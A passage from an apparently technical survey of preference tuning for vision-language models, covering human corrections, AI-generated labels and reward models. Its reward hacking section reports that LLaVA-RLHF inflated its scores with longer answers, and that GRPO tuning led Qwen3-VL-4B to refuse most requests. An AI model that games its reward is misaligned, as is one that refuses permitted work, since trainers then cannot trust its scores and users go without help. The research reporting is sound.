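$$\log \pi(y \mid I,x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid I,x,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid I,x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of corrected tokens, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$ keeps longer answers from scoring higher. The paper uses $\gamma = 5$. In a 60-token answer with 10 corrected tokens, $N$ is 50 + 50 = 100, so the corrections carry half of the weight instead of the sixth they would carry if all tokens counted equally.

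The evaluation used the same 146 prompts as the VQAv2 experiment. The full method includes tuning on VQAv2, so the second row of the table shows the improvement without any corrections.

| Muffin (13 billion parameters) | Answers with false objects | Wrong positions | Wrong numbers | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 tuning only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
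| With corrections, ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
| With corrections, weighted DPO | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

The paper's abstract reports that 1,400 corrections reduced hallucination by 34.8%, but that figure covers only false objects. The reduction across all types of hallucination was about 26%, and half of it came from VQAv2. The improvements on objects and positions came from the corrections, since VQAv2 didn't help with either. The evidence for the weighting is weak, since it reduced faulty answers only from 84 to 81 and made number errors slightly more common.

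On Object HalBench, the share of answers with a false object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. GPT-4V's share was 13.6%, but its answers mentioned about twice as many objects. The effect on helpfulness was mixed. On LLaVA Bench, which is scored by GPT-4, Muffin's score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, while its scores for detailed description and complex reasoning fell by 4.4 and 6.1 points. Correction teaches a model to avoid false claims, but none of the pairs in the data train it to mention something it left out.

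Yu and colleagues compared corrections with rankings by training their model on each. It reached about the same hallucination rate with 200 corrections as with 2,200 hallucination rankings from LLaVA-RLHF. This is a fairer test than the abstract's comparison with the finished LLaVA-RLHF model, which used 10,000 labels, a different language model and a different training method.

However, even this test changed both the type of label and the model that produced the answers. The corrected answers came from Muffin itself, whereas the ranked ones came from Sun's model, so Muffin may have learned less from the rankings partly because they concerned another model's mistakes. The results on LLaVA fit that explanation, since the same data and method reduced its hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin. Corrections are probably more informative than rankings,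 but the elevenfold reduction in labels may not carry over to other models.

### Getting annotators to agree

Expert annotators disagree too. Multimodal RewardBench uses 5,211 answer pairs to test how well AI judges pick the better answer. Yasunaga and colleagues had three experts judge each long answer. In early trials, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct in only 61% of cases.

If each annotator independently reaches the right verdict with probability $p$, the chance that all three agree is

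$$P(\text{all agree}) = p^3 + (1-p)^3$$

An agreement rate of 61% then corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.85. Real annotators aren't independent, and some questions are much harder than others, but the formula shows how annotators who are each reliable can still disagree often.

Part of the problem was that some annotators flagged details nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Under the revised instructions, annotators were to look only for major errors, meaning a serious misreading of the image, a clear flaw in reasoning, or a plain factual mistake. Major omissions also counted. A caption that reads "this is a photo of a person" contains no false statement, but it is a bad answer to a request for a detailed description.

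Unanimous verdicts on correctness rose to 75%, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.91. Agreement on which of two answers was better rose from 63% to 75%. Better instructions therefore removed about a third of the disagreement and cost little compared with hiring more people. The team then settled the remaining splits on correctness by majority vote and dropped comparisons that ended in a tie or a three-way split.

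Dropping close comparisons makes a benchmark cleaner, but it is less clearly right for training data. A model trained only on obvious cases gets no guidance on close ones, like the kitchen with the misread clock, which it will keep facing as its obvious errors disappear.

### What the labels cover

Preference tuning tends to improve the behaviors that the labels cover. LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V both concentrate on hallucination in still images. MM-RLHF is broader, but 79% of its questions are about ordinary image understanding. Another 4,235 (14%) are about video, and 1,999 (7%) are about safety.

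Zhang and colleagues trained several models on it, including LLaVA-OV-7B, a 2024 successor to LLaVA-1.5. Gains on video tests were uneven. The score on VideoChatGPT, which tests conversation about videos, rose from 2.87 to 3.22, but accuracy on Video-MME, which tests understanding across many subjects, barely changed (58.29% to 58.33% without captions). On a test with very large, detailed images, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 47.0%. The team attributes the lack of improvement on that test to the dataset having few such images, since they had selected images by similarity and not by resolution.

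A small number of safety labels seems to have had a large effect. LLaVA-OV-7B's average rate of unsafe behaviour across a set of safety tests fell from 40.2% to 13.9% after tuning. But the largest improvements were on two tasks taken from VLGuard, which had also supplied some of the training data. The tuned model did slightly worse against images altered to make it describe something else, with successful attacks rising from 37% to 40%.

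Hallucination changed little by comparison. The share of LLaVA-OV-7B's descriptions with a false object fell from 44.0% to 41.7%, despite more than 120,000 preference pairs. RLHF-V achieved a far larger drop with about 1,400 corrections aimed at hallucination. The base models and scoring differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the number of labels is a poor predictor of the effect.

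Language coverage is harder to assess. MM-RLHF's eight experts had strong English, and its results on two Chinese tests were mixed. All three models the team trained improved on the Chinese version of MMBench, one by 13 points, but they got slightly worse on a Chinese test with high-resolution images, where the main difficulty may have been the resolution. Finding good annotators in smaller languages can also be difficult. Dagens PS, citing the broadcaster Yle, reports that a company recruited Swedish-speaking annotators by promising at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

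Models that generate images need separate preference labels, for which people compare two pictures made from the same prompt. Rankings of written answers about a photograph can't replace these comparisons.

### When models outgrow their annotators

Human labels will arguably also become scarcer as models improve, even if budgets grow. A label is useful only if the annotator can tell which answer is better. Improved models make fewer mistakes, so annotators have to read more answers to find each one. The remaining mistakes are also harder to spot, so fewer people have the knowledge to recognise them.

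The effect on price can be large. If an annotator earns $w$ per hour and takes $t$ hours to check an answer, a share $e$ of answers contains an error, and the annotator catches an error with probability $d$, then the average cost of finding a faulty answer is

$$\frac{w\,t}{e\,d}$$

Suppose a labeler earning $31 an hour spends eight minutes on each answer, half of the answers contain an error, and the labeler catches 90% of the errors. Finding one faulty answer then costs about $9. If the model improves until only 5% of its answers contain an error, and the errors are subtle enough that a specialist earning $105 an hour catches half of them in the same eight minutes per answer, the cost rises to $560. The error and detection rates are invented, but the terms multiply, so modest changes in each can make a faulty answer many times more expensive to find.

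Mercor's chief executive claims that laboratories want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, according to Dagens PS. The same report describes a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems that he believes no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT answer them within half an hour. Al Bayan reports that a speech and language consultant said a model had learned so quickly from her corrections that it needed her much less after a few weeks. These are anecdotes, and Mercor benefits from the impression that experts are scarce. High demand also suggests that laboratories still find human judgment worth buying.

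The argument is weaker for everyday images. Checking whether a photograph contains a dog takes no special training and stays just as easy however good the model becomes. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it. Yasunaga and colleagues had experts review answers to mathematics and college-level questions that had reached the correct final result, and the experts found flawed reasoning in about 40% of them. An automatic check of the final result alone would have passed every one. The models that wrote the answers date from 2024 or earlier, and the share may well be lower now.

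### The case for paying anyway

Zhang and colleagues accept that human annotation is expensive and hard to scale, but they paid for it because they believe current models miss small differences between answers, and because people notice when the question itself is flawed. In one example, a geometry problem asks for the length of a line but doesn't give enough information to work it out. Two models attempted an answer anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as labeler, ranked one of those wrong attempts first, which would have taught a model trained on its ranking to answer problems that can't be solved. The human annotators pointed out that the problem had no solution.

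MM-RLHF also compares two ways of tuning LLaVA-OV-7B. In one, the model trained on its own answers, eight per question, ranked by a reward model. In the other, it trained on the dataset's human-ranked pairs, which worked far better. But the human-ranked answers came from much stronger models, so the gain may come as much from better answers as from better labels. The experiment shows that the dataset is useful, but not that people had to label it.

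In a more direct test, GPT-4o picked the answer that people preferred in 74% of 170 pairs. The test counts the human verdict as correct, so GPT-4o could not have outscored the annotators even if its judgment had been better. Agreement was only 56% on short questions but 95% on long ones, which took annotators more than eight minutes each. Each question type had only ten questions, so these percentages are imprecise. If the pattern holds, though, much of MM-RLHF's annotation labour went to questions on which an AI labeler would have given nearly the same verdicts.

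## Preference labels from other AI models

If a model's judgments nearly match a person's, a developer can use the model to label preferences instead. The developer gives a vision-language model the image, the prompt and several answers. The model rates the answers or chooses one, and the developer turns the result into preference pairs. Researchers call these labels AI feedback. They are much cheaper than human labels, but their quality depends heavily on what the developer asks the model to judge.

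### Ratings from GPT-4V

Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, used GPT-4V to label a dataset called VLFeedback. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, describe an enlarged version with 82,400 prompts. At least four models from a pool of 12 answered each prompt. GPT-4V then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness ($s_h$), faithfulness to the image ($s_v$) and ethics ($s_e$), and gave its reasons. The overall score is the average:

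$$s = \frac{s_h + s_v + s_e}{3}$$

For any two answers to the same prompt, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer. The team dropped ties, leaving 399,400 pairs.

They trained Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model from Alibaba, on these pairs with DPO and called the result Silkie. Its perception score on MME rose from 1,439 to 1,540, and its scores on two tests of mathematics and college-level questions also improved. Two other teams later tested Silkie on Object HalBench, and both found that it gave fewer answers with false objects than Qwen-VL-Chat did. In one of those tests, the share of such answers fell from 40.4% to 27.1%.

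GPT-4V's ratings contributed more than a preference for long answers or for GPT-4V's own answers. The MME perception score fell to 1,334 when Li and colleagues always marked the longest answer as preferred, and to 1,210 when they always marked GPT-4V's answer as preferred. The second drop occurred partly because the model started writing detailed replies where the test required a fixed format.

However, the ratings helped only in large numbers. Silkie barely improved when trained on about 16,000 prompts, less than a fifth of the dataset. The range of topics the prompts covered also mattered, as it does with human labels. Only 2,127 prompts tested safety, and training on the whole dataset made little difference to safety scores. Training on the safety prompts alone raised the average safety score from 5.71 to 7.19.

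### Where GPT-4V's ratings go wrong

In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with one another. An earlier check of 100 pairs for *Silkie* found 83.1% agreement, but with samples this small the difference could be due to chance.

If annotators' errors are independent, as assumed for Multimodal RewardBench, 76% agreement between two annotators means that each is right about 86% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4V was as accurate as another annotator.

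GPT-4V's errors may follow a pattern, as the errors in LLaVA's training text did. A single model labelling 82,400 prompts can make the same kind of mistake thousands of times.

One prompt asked whether there was an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. All the annotators saw the clock, but GPT-4V missed it. GPT-4V gave the answer that denied there was a clock 5 on every aspect. It gave the correct answer 5 for helpfulness, 5 for ethics and 1 for faithfulness, an average of 3.7, so the pair taught the model the wrong answer. GPT-4V also gave two contradictory answers full marks for helpfulness.

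In another case GPT-4V preferred a long, rambling description of two cows to a single short sentence, even though it had marked the long description down for calling the picture black and white. Li and colleagues warn that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers. It also rated its own answers highest, at 4.70 on average, compared with 3.95 for the next best model. GPT-4V was probably the best of the 12 models, so the gap doesn't prove favouritism, but nobody can measure any bias from GPT-4V's ratings alone.

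### Judging one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, a follow-up to RLHF-V, wanted to replace GPT-4V with open models, which anyone can download and run. Open models were poor at rating whole answers, so the team gave them a simpler task:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt, with the same settings and different random seeds.
2. A small language model splits each answer into single factual claims and leaves out opinions.
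3. The language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question.
4. The labeler, a vision-language model, answers each question from the image. The method compares its probability of answering "yes" ($p_{yes}$) with its probability of answering "no" ($p_{no}$).
5. A claim counts as rejected if $p_{no} > p_{yes}$. The score of an answer is $S = -n_{rej}$, where $n_{rej}$ is the number of rejected claims.
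6. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a blue apron selling oranges at a market stall with crates behind it, and the model writes three captions.

| Invented caption | Rejected claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. "A woman in a green apron is selling oranges. A bicycle leans against her stall. It is a cheerful scene." | Green apron, bicycle | −2 |
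| B. "A woman in a blue apron is selling oranges. A bicycle leans against her stall." | Bicycle | −1 |
| C. "A woman in a blue apron is selling oranges. There are crates behind her stall." | None | 0 |

For caption A, the questions are whether a woman is selling oranges, whether her apron is green and whether a bicycle leans against the stall. If the labeler gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.7 on the question about the apron, the claim that it is green is rejected. There is no question about whether the scene is cheerful, because that is an opinion.

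The three captions allow three pairs: C over B, C over A, and B over A. In the last pair, the preferred caption still contains the invented bicycle. But the rejected caption contains it too, so the model mainly learns the colour of the apron from this pair.

Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt, chosen at random. They also drop pairs whose preferred answer is too short, so that preferred and rejected answers have almost the same average length. Without this step, the model could learn to avoid rejected claims by saying less. Like RLHF-V's corrections, the method still does not reward mentioning something important.

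The team also tried scoring answers by the share of claims rejected instead of the number. Agreement with people fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the tuned model mentioned false objects in 27.1% of its answers, up from 13.3%. This is probably because adding obvious true claims to an answer lowers the share rejected, even if a false claim remains.

### How good the labels are

To test the labels, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on equal amounts of data from different labelers. The table shows the results on Object HalBench and on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

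| Labels used to tune LLaVA-1.5-7B | Agreement with people | Answers with a false object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4V's ratings from VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |
| Open labeler, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| Open labeler, single claims | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| Smaller open labeler, single claims | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |

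Splitting answers into claims made the labels much more useful. When the open labeler rated whole answers, the model tuned on its labels hallucinated almost as much as the original. With claim splitting, even a labeler with 12 billion parameters produced useful labels.

The agreement figures are inflated because a pair counts as correct if people consider the preferred answer at least as good as the rejected one. Ties therefore count as agreement, and even random labels would score above 50%. This helps explain why VLFeedback scores 92.3% here but 76% in its own test. The samples may also have been small, since 96.7%, 90.0%, 83.3% and 66.7% match 29, 27, 25 and 20 correct pairs out of 30. If there were only 30 pairs, the large and small open labelers differed by two pairs.

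The table also doesn't show that open models judge better than GPT-4V. The smaller open labeler agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-4V did, yet its labels reduced hallucination more. Label accuracy can't explain the larger reduction, but it might be due to where the answers came from. VLFeedback's answers came from 12 different models, while the claim-splitting method labelled answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B itself.

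### Two answers from the same model

A separate experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues took the prompts from RLHF-V, the dataset of human corrections, and compared three sets of pairs:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Answers with a false object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Original answer in RLHF-V | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| Sampled from LLaVA-1.5-7B | Sampled from LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10.1% | 80.1% |
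| Human correction | Sampled from LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.7% | 73.3% |

Replacing the model's own preferred answers with human corrections made the preferred answers more accurate but training less effective. The team suspects that the corrections brought shallow bias back into the preference pairs. Two answers sampled from the same model are worded in similar ways, so more of the difference between them is about the image.

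The comparison with RLHF-V's original pairs is less fair to human labels. None of the answers in that dataset came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the annotators corrected other models' mistakes. The experiment therefore shows an advantage for using the model's own answers, but not that an AI labeler would beat people who labeled those same answers.

### Results for the full method

The full method repeats the process four times, with 4,000 prompts per round and new answers from the latest version of the model. LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter model from the same family, labeled the answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. In a separate run, a 12-billion-parameter model labeled its own answers.

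The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that contained a false object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, a reduction of 81%. When people checked 146 answers for any kind of hallucination, the share with at least one fell from 67.1% to 44.5%, a reduction of 34%. As with RLHF-V, the reduction was much larger for false objects than for hallucinations overall. The model's score on MMStar, a general test, rose slightly, from 33.3 to 35.4.

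The tuned model mentioned false objects slightly less often than its labeler, LLaVA-NeXT, which did so in 12.6% of its answers. This is possible because the labeler only has to recognise false claims, and it may be better at that than at avoiding them in its own answers. But the preference labels didn't pass on the labeler's other abilities. On a benchmark built by the same team, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4V, the tuned model won 22.5% of comparisons overall and LLaVA-NeXT won 35.4%.

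### What AI labels cost

Li and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4V's ratings at $0.004 per prompt, or about $330 for the whole dataset. They saved money by having it rate four answers on all three aspects in a single request. Training took up to 20 hours on 16 A100 processors, which would cost more than the labels at any price above about $1 per processor hour.

They say this is 1/45 of the human cost, but they also list LLaVA-RLHF's human labels at $0.50 each, which would make it 1/125. At the $0.30 that LLaVA-RLHF's developers reported, it would be 1/75. All three ratios understate the saving because they compare the cost of rating four answers to a prompt with the cost of a single human comparison. The ratios also don't account for differences in quality.

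Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe a method called HSA-DPO in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*. GPT-4 and GPT-4V first labelled a small set of answers sentence by sentence, giving each hallucination's type and severity and a reason. The team trained an open model on those labels to detect hallucinations, and LLaVA-1.5-13B then rewrote the faulty sentences. Each original answer and its rewrite form a preference pair, and training gives more weight to answers with more severe errors.

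Most of the reduction in false objects depended on the detector's labels. The original LLaVA-1.5 mentioned false objects in 46.3% of its answers. Tuning it on the full pipeline's pairs cut that rate to 5.3%, but tuning it on pairs that the rewriting model produced without the detector's labels cut it only to 42.1%.

Xiao and colleagues compare the cost of 16,000 preference pairs from three sources:

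| Labeler | Time per pair | Total cost | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Over 20 seconds | $4,800 | 30 cents |
| GPT-4V | 8 seconds | $1,600 | 10 cents |
| HSA-DPO's pipeline | 5 seconds | $600 | 3.75 cents |

The pipeline therefore cost 12.5% as much as people and 37.5% as much as GPT-4V. The $600 isn't broken down, so it is unclear whether it includes the initial labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4V, or the 5.7 hours of training that the comparison lists separately. The human figure matches LLaVA-RLHF's rate of 30 cents for choosing between two answers. Marking every false sentence with a type, a severity and a reason would take a person much longer than 20 seconds, so the pipeline's advantage over people is probably larger than the table shows.

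GPT-4V's price also depends on the task. It was 25 times higher per pair here than per prompt for VLFeedback.

Control is a stronger reason than price to use open labelers. They have no fee per request, but they need computing time. Data collection for RLAIF-V's 7-billion-parameter model took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, or 384 processor hours, eight times as much as the training. At an assumed price of $2 per processor hour, that comes to about $770 for 16,000 prompts. VLFeedback's labels cost less than that for five times as many prompts.

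### When the labeler disappears

OpenAI withdrew gpt-4-vision-preview, the model used to label VLFeedback. On 6 June 2024, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw the model in six months, and from 17 June only existing users could still use it. New users therefore could not run the labeler when the paper on the enlarged dataset appeared that October. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Has GPT-4 Vision Preview been replaced or removed?*, a developer whose app relied on the model quotes the resulting error message.

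Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, instead planned to upgrade customers' copies of the model to a version of GPT-4 Turbo, starting no sooner than 27 January 2025, according to its *model retirements*. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* warned that the upgrade would break some image features. For labelling, an automatic upgrade could be worse than an error message, because a developer might collect part of a dataset from one model and the rest from another without noticing.

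OpenAI's *Deprecations* also gave a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for the replacement, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. In a later schedule, OpenAI set 11 December 2026 for GPT-5, about 16 months after its release, and 14 January 2027 for the remaining versions of GPT-4o. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but preview models may get only two weeks. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

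Existing labels remain usable when the model that produced them is no longer available, but developers cannot label new answers by the same standard. This matters most for methods like RLAIF-V that need new labels in every round. Old labels also become harder to check. Between the two versions of VLFeedback, the average score for LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers fell from 3.98 to 3.06, while most other models' scores barely changed. The enlarged version added only about 2,100 prompts, too few to explain the drop. Running GPT-4V again on the same answers would help show whether its ratings were unstable, but that is no longer possible.

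Contracts can also restrict the use of AI labels. In 2023, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. A university's research model may not count as a competitor, but a company that sells its own assistant would risk breaching the terms.

A developer who runs an open labeler can keep a copy of it indefinitely. RLAIF-V computes its scores from the labeler's probabilities rather than from randomly sampled text, so the same copy should give nearly the same scores years later. A developer can also keep HSA-DPO's detector, but it is only partly independent of closed models because it learned from labels that GPT-4 and GPT-4V wrote. Large developers can also use their own previous generation of models as judges, as Qwen3-VL's developers did.

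## Reward models trained on preference labels

A preference label applies only to the answers that someone compared, but a model generates new ones throughout training. LLaVA-RLHF's developers, for example, had 10,000 human comparisons but ran reinforcement learning on about 72,000 prompts. Developers therefore train a reward model on labelled pairs so that it can score any answer. They also use reward models to pick the best of several answers or to filter training data.

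### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually start with a vision-language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then minimize this loss on the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with a learned score in place of the probability ratio. Suppose a photograph shows a red bus, and the reward model gives 1.2 to an answer that says "red" and 0.2 to one that says "green". The difference is 1, so the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the correct preference, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would change the scores much more.

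The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. A high score therefore predicts only that labelers will prefer the answer to lower-scoring ones, not that the answer is correct.

### Reward hacking

A reward model is an imperfect copy of the labeler's judgment. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce answers that score well, and some of those score well because of the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises this way without the answers getting better.

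Sun and colleagues ran into this problem with LLaVA-RLHF. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rates general answer quality on LLaVA-Bench and checks for hallucination on MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| RLHF, 7-billion-parameter reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
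| RLHF, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Fact-RLHF, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Ordinary RLHF raised the LLaVA-Bench score by up to 7 points but didn't reduce hallucination, even though the labelers had been told to judge answers on hallucination first. Sun's team found that the model had learned to get reward by writing longer answers. Neither a larger reward model nor the penalty for drifting from the starting model solved the problem.

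In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on preference data about helpfulness and safety. One comparison method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. It raised the share of safe answers from 43.7% to 70.7% on SIUO, a test of requests that become risky only when text and image are combined. But the share of effective answers fell from 92.2% to 24.0%, and the share that were both safe and effective fell from 40.7% to 9.6%. The model had probably learned to refuse too often.

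The model's average score across eight benchmarks fell by only 0.4 points, so it did not reflect the collapse. With PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, 88.0% of answers remained effective, so the damage depends on the training method as well as the reward.

### Giving the reward model captions

Sun's team suspected that their reward model often couldn't detect false claims from the image alone. In Fact-RLHF, they therefore gave it text about the image, both while training it and when it scored answers. For COCO photographs, the text was the five human-written captions. For A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge, it was three written explanations of each answer. If an answer mentions a dog and none of the captions do, the reward model can use that mismatch to lower the score.

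The MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.8 to 2.1, and the MMBench score regained most of what it had lost under ordinary RLHF. However, Fact-RLHF also penalized long answers and wrong answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the captions contributed. The length penalty might explain part of the gain, since longer answers were the original problem. Sun's team also acknowledges that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench.

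The captions are another outside resource, and most images lack them. A reward model that relies on them may also penalize a true detail that the captions omit.

The same reward model was of little use for filtering training data. Sun's team used it to remove 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's data, but LLaVA-Bench scores stayed within a point of the original 81.0, and the other benchmarks hardly changed.

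### Writing a critique before scoring

MM-RLHF's annotators wrote reasons for their scores, which ordinary reward models do not use. Zhang and colleagues used these reasons to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes a critique of an answer, then uses the critique to score the answer. Its loss adds two terms, one for predicting the words of the critique and one for ranking a pair of answers correctly.

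The annotators' reasons were accurate but short, so GPT-4o expanded them into fuller explanations, with instructions not to add anything speculative. The reward model therefore depends on a closed AI model as well as on human labels.

Zhang's team tested each version on the 170 pairs they had also given to GPT-4o. The stricter measure gives credit for a question only if the reward model correctly ranks every pair of answers to it.

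| Version of the reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 75% | 50% |
| Critiques learned from the annotators' own words | 79% | 57% |
| Critiques learned from GPT-4o's expanded versions | 85% | 67% |
| Human explanation supplied at the time of scoring | 93% | 87% |

The last row suggests that most of the remaining errors came from bad critiques. Safety questions were an exception, because the model ranked only 69% of those pairs correctly even with a human explanation. The benefit also depended on answer length, with accuracy rising from 70% to 100% on long answers but falling from 79% to 71% on short ones. The test is small, so these figures are rough.

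The advantage shrank on data from other sources. On VL-RewardBench, an independent test of judges, the critique-writing model scored about 50%, the same as guessing between two answers. It still beat much larger open models, but GPT-4o scored 62%.

Later work casts doubt on whether critiques are necessary. *BaseReward* (2025) describes a reward model that outputs only a score. The paper reports improvements of 11.9% on MM-RLHF's test and 14.2% on VL-RewardBench over the previous best. The model is also much faster because it doesn't generate any text before scoring.

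### How often judges pick the better answer

Yasunaga and colleagues tested general vision-language models as judges on the answer pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%.

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of long answers | 62.6% | 63.5% | 62.6% | 53.3% |
| Human preference between long answers | 67.8% | 67.7% | 69.0% | 55.2% |
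| College-level knowledge | 73.9% | 66.3% | 72.0% | 50.5% |
| Mathematics | 68.6% | 68.9% | 67.6% | 53.5% |
| Coding | 65.1% | 55.5% | 62.1% | 49.3% |
| Social bias | 76.8% | 94.5% | 74.8% | 20.1% |
| Hateful memes | 60.6% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Short questions about images | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Overall | 72.0% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 48.9% |

The best judges did well on short questions but got more than a third of the comparisons wrong when they had to find factual or visual errors in long answers. Spotting such errors matters most for reducing hallucination in detailed descriptions. LLaVA-1.5-13B, from the model family used in much alignment research, was no better than chance overall.

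The bias category is a weak test of judgment. It asks questions such as whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the correct answer is always "unclear", so a judge that always prefers "unclear" would score 100% without looking at the image. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's safety tasks for this reason.

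These judges date from 2024, and specialised reward models have since outscored them. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists R1-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2025 that reasons before it judges, at 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. The public version of the benchmark omits the hateful memes for licensing reasons. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score would be about 73%, so R1-Reward's lead is probably closer to 9 points than 10. On VL-RewardBench, R1-Reward picked the better answer in 85.7% of hallucination cases but only 64.8% of reasoning cases, according to *BaseReward*. On three newer benchmarks, two of which require choosing the best of four answers, it scored between 44.9% and 61.2%.

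General models from 2026 also make many mistakes. Zou and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven sets of preference pairs, showing each pair in both orders. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is not one of the year's strongest models, scored 75.0%. A critic the team trained from Qwen3-VL-4B scored 76.9%, and an ordinary reward model of the same size scored higher still. Two of the seven sets came from the same sources as the training data, which favours the trained models.

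Overall accuracy may also not show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. *OSReward* (2026), which tests 27 judges on records of AI systems operating computers, therefore separately counts the successes a judge accepts and the failures it rejects. Lenient mistakes are arguably worse for training, because each one rewards a failure.

### Judging without the image

A reward model could score well on many tests without using the picture. For instance, if the rejected answers in a dataset tend to contain odd extra details, the model can learn to penalize odd details instead of checking whether they are true.

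Li, Wen and colleagues tested this in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), with reward models built from InternVL2-8B, a 2024 model. They used three datasets: VLFeedback, which has GPT-4V's ratings; RLHF-V, which has human corrections; and POVID, whose rejected answers are good answers with hallucinations deliberately inserted. They removed the images during training, during testing, or both, and measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

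| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Removing the images from a reward model that was trained with them lowered its score by only 2.8 points on average. A reward model that never received an image picked the better answer about as often as one that did. The RLHF-V result is surprising because annotators changed only the false parts of each answer, which should have left few clues in the wording about which answer was better.

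Some answers are bad whatever the picture shows, so high accuracy without images doesn't by itself prove a fault. Stronger evidence is that average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1% when each reward model was tested on the other two datasets. The model trained on POVID was perfect on its own data but scored 47.8% on one of the other two.

Li and colleagues then divided the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only reward model ranked them correctly. The ordinary reward model, which had the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. So the ordinary model was relying largely on the same clues in the text. Text-only accuracy stayed high after the team balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, so answer length explained only a little of this.

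Their remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one and weights each pair by

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where the two losses are those of the text-only and main models on that pair. If the text-only model has a loss of 1.2 and the main model 0.4, the weight is 0.75. If the text-only model finds the pair easy, with a loss of 0.1, the weight drops to 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that need the image. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, at a cost of 1.2 points on familiar ones. This remedy needs no new labels.

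### What these errors do to training

If a reward model's errors were random, training could still work despite many of them. At 72% accuracy, 72 of every 100 comparisons would push the model towards better answers and 28 would push it away, a net of 44 in the right direction. At 63%, the accuracy of the best judges on long answers, the net would be 26, so the model would still improve, but more slowly.

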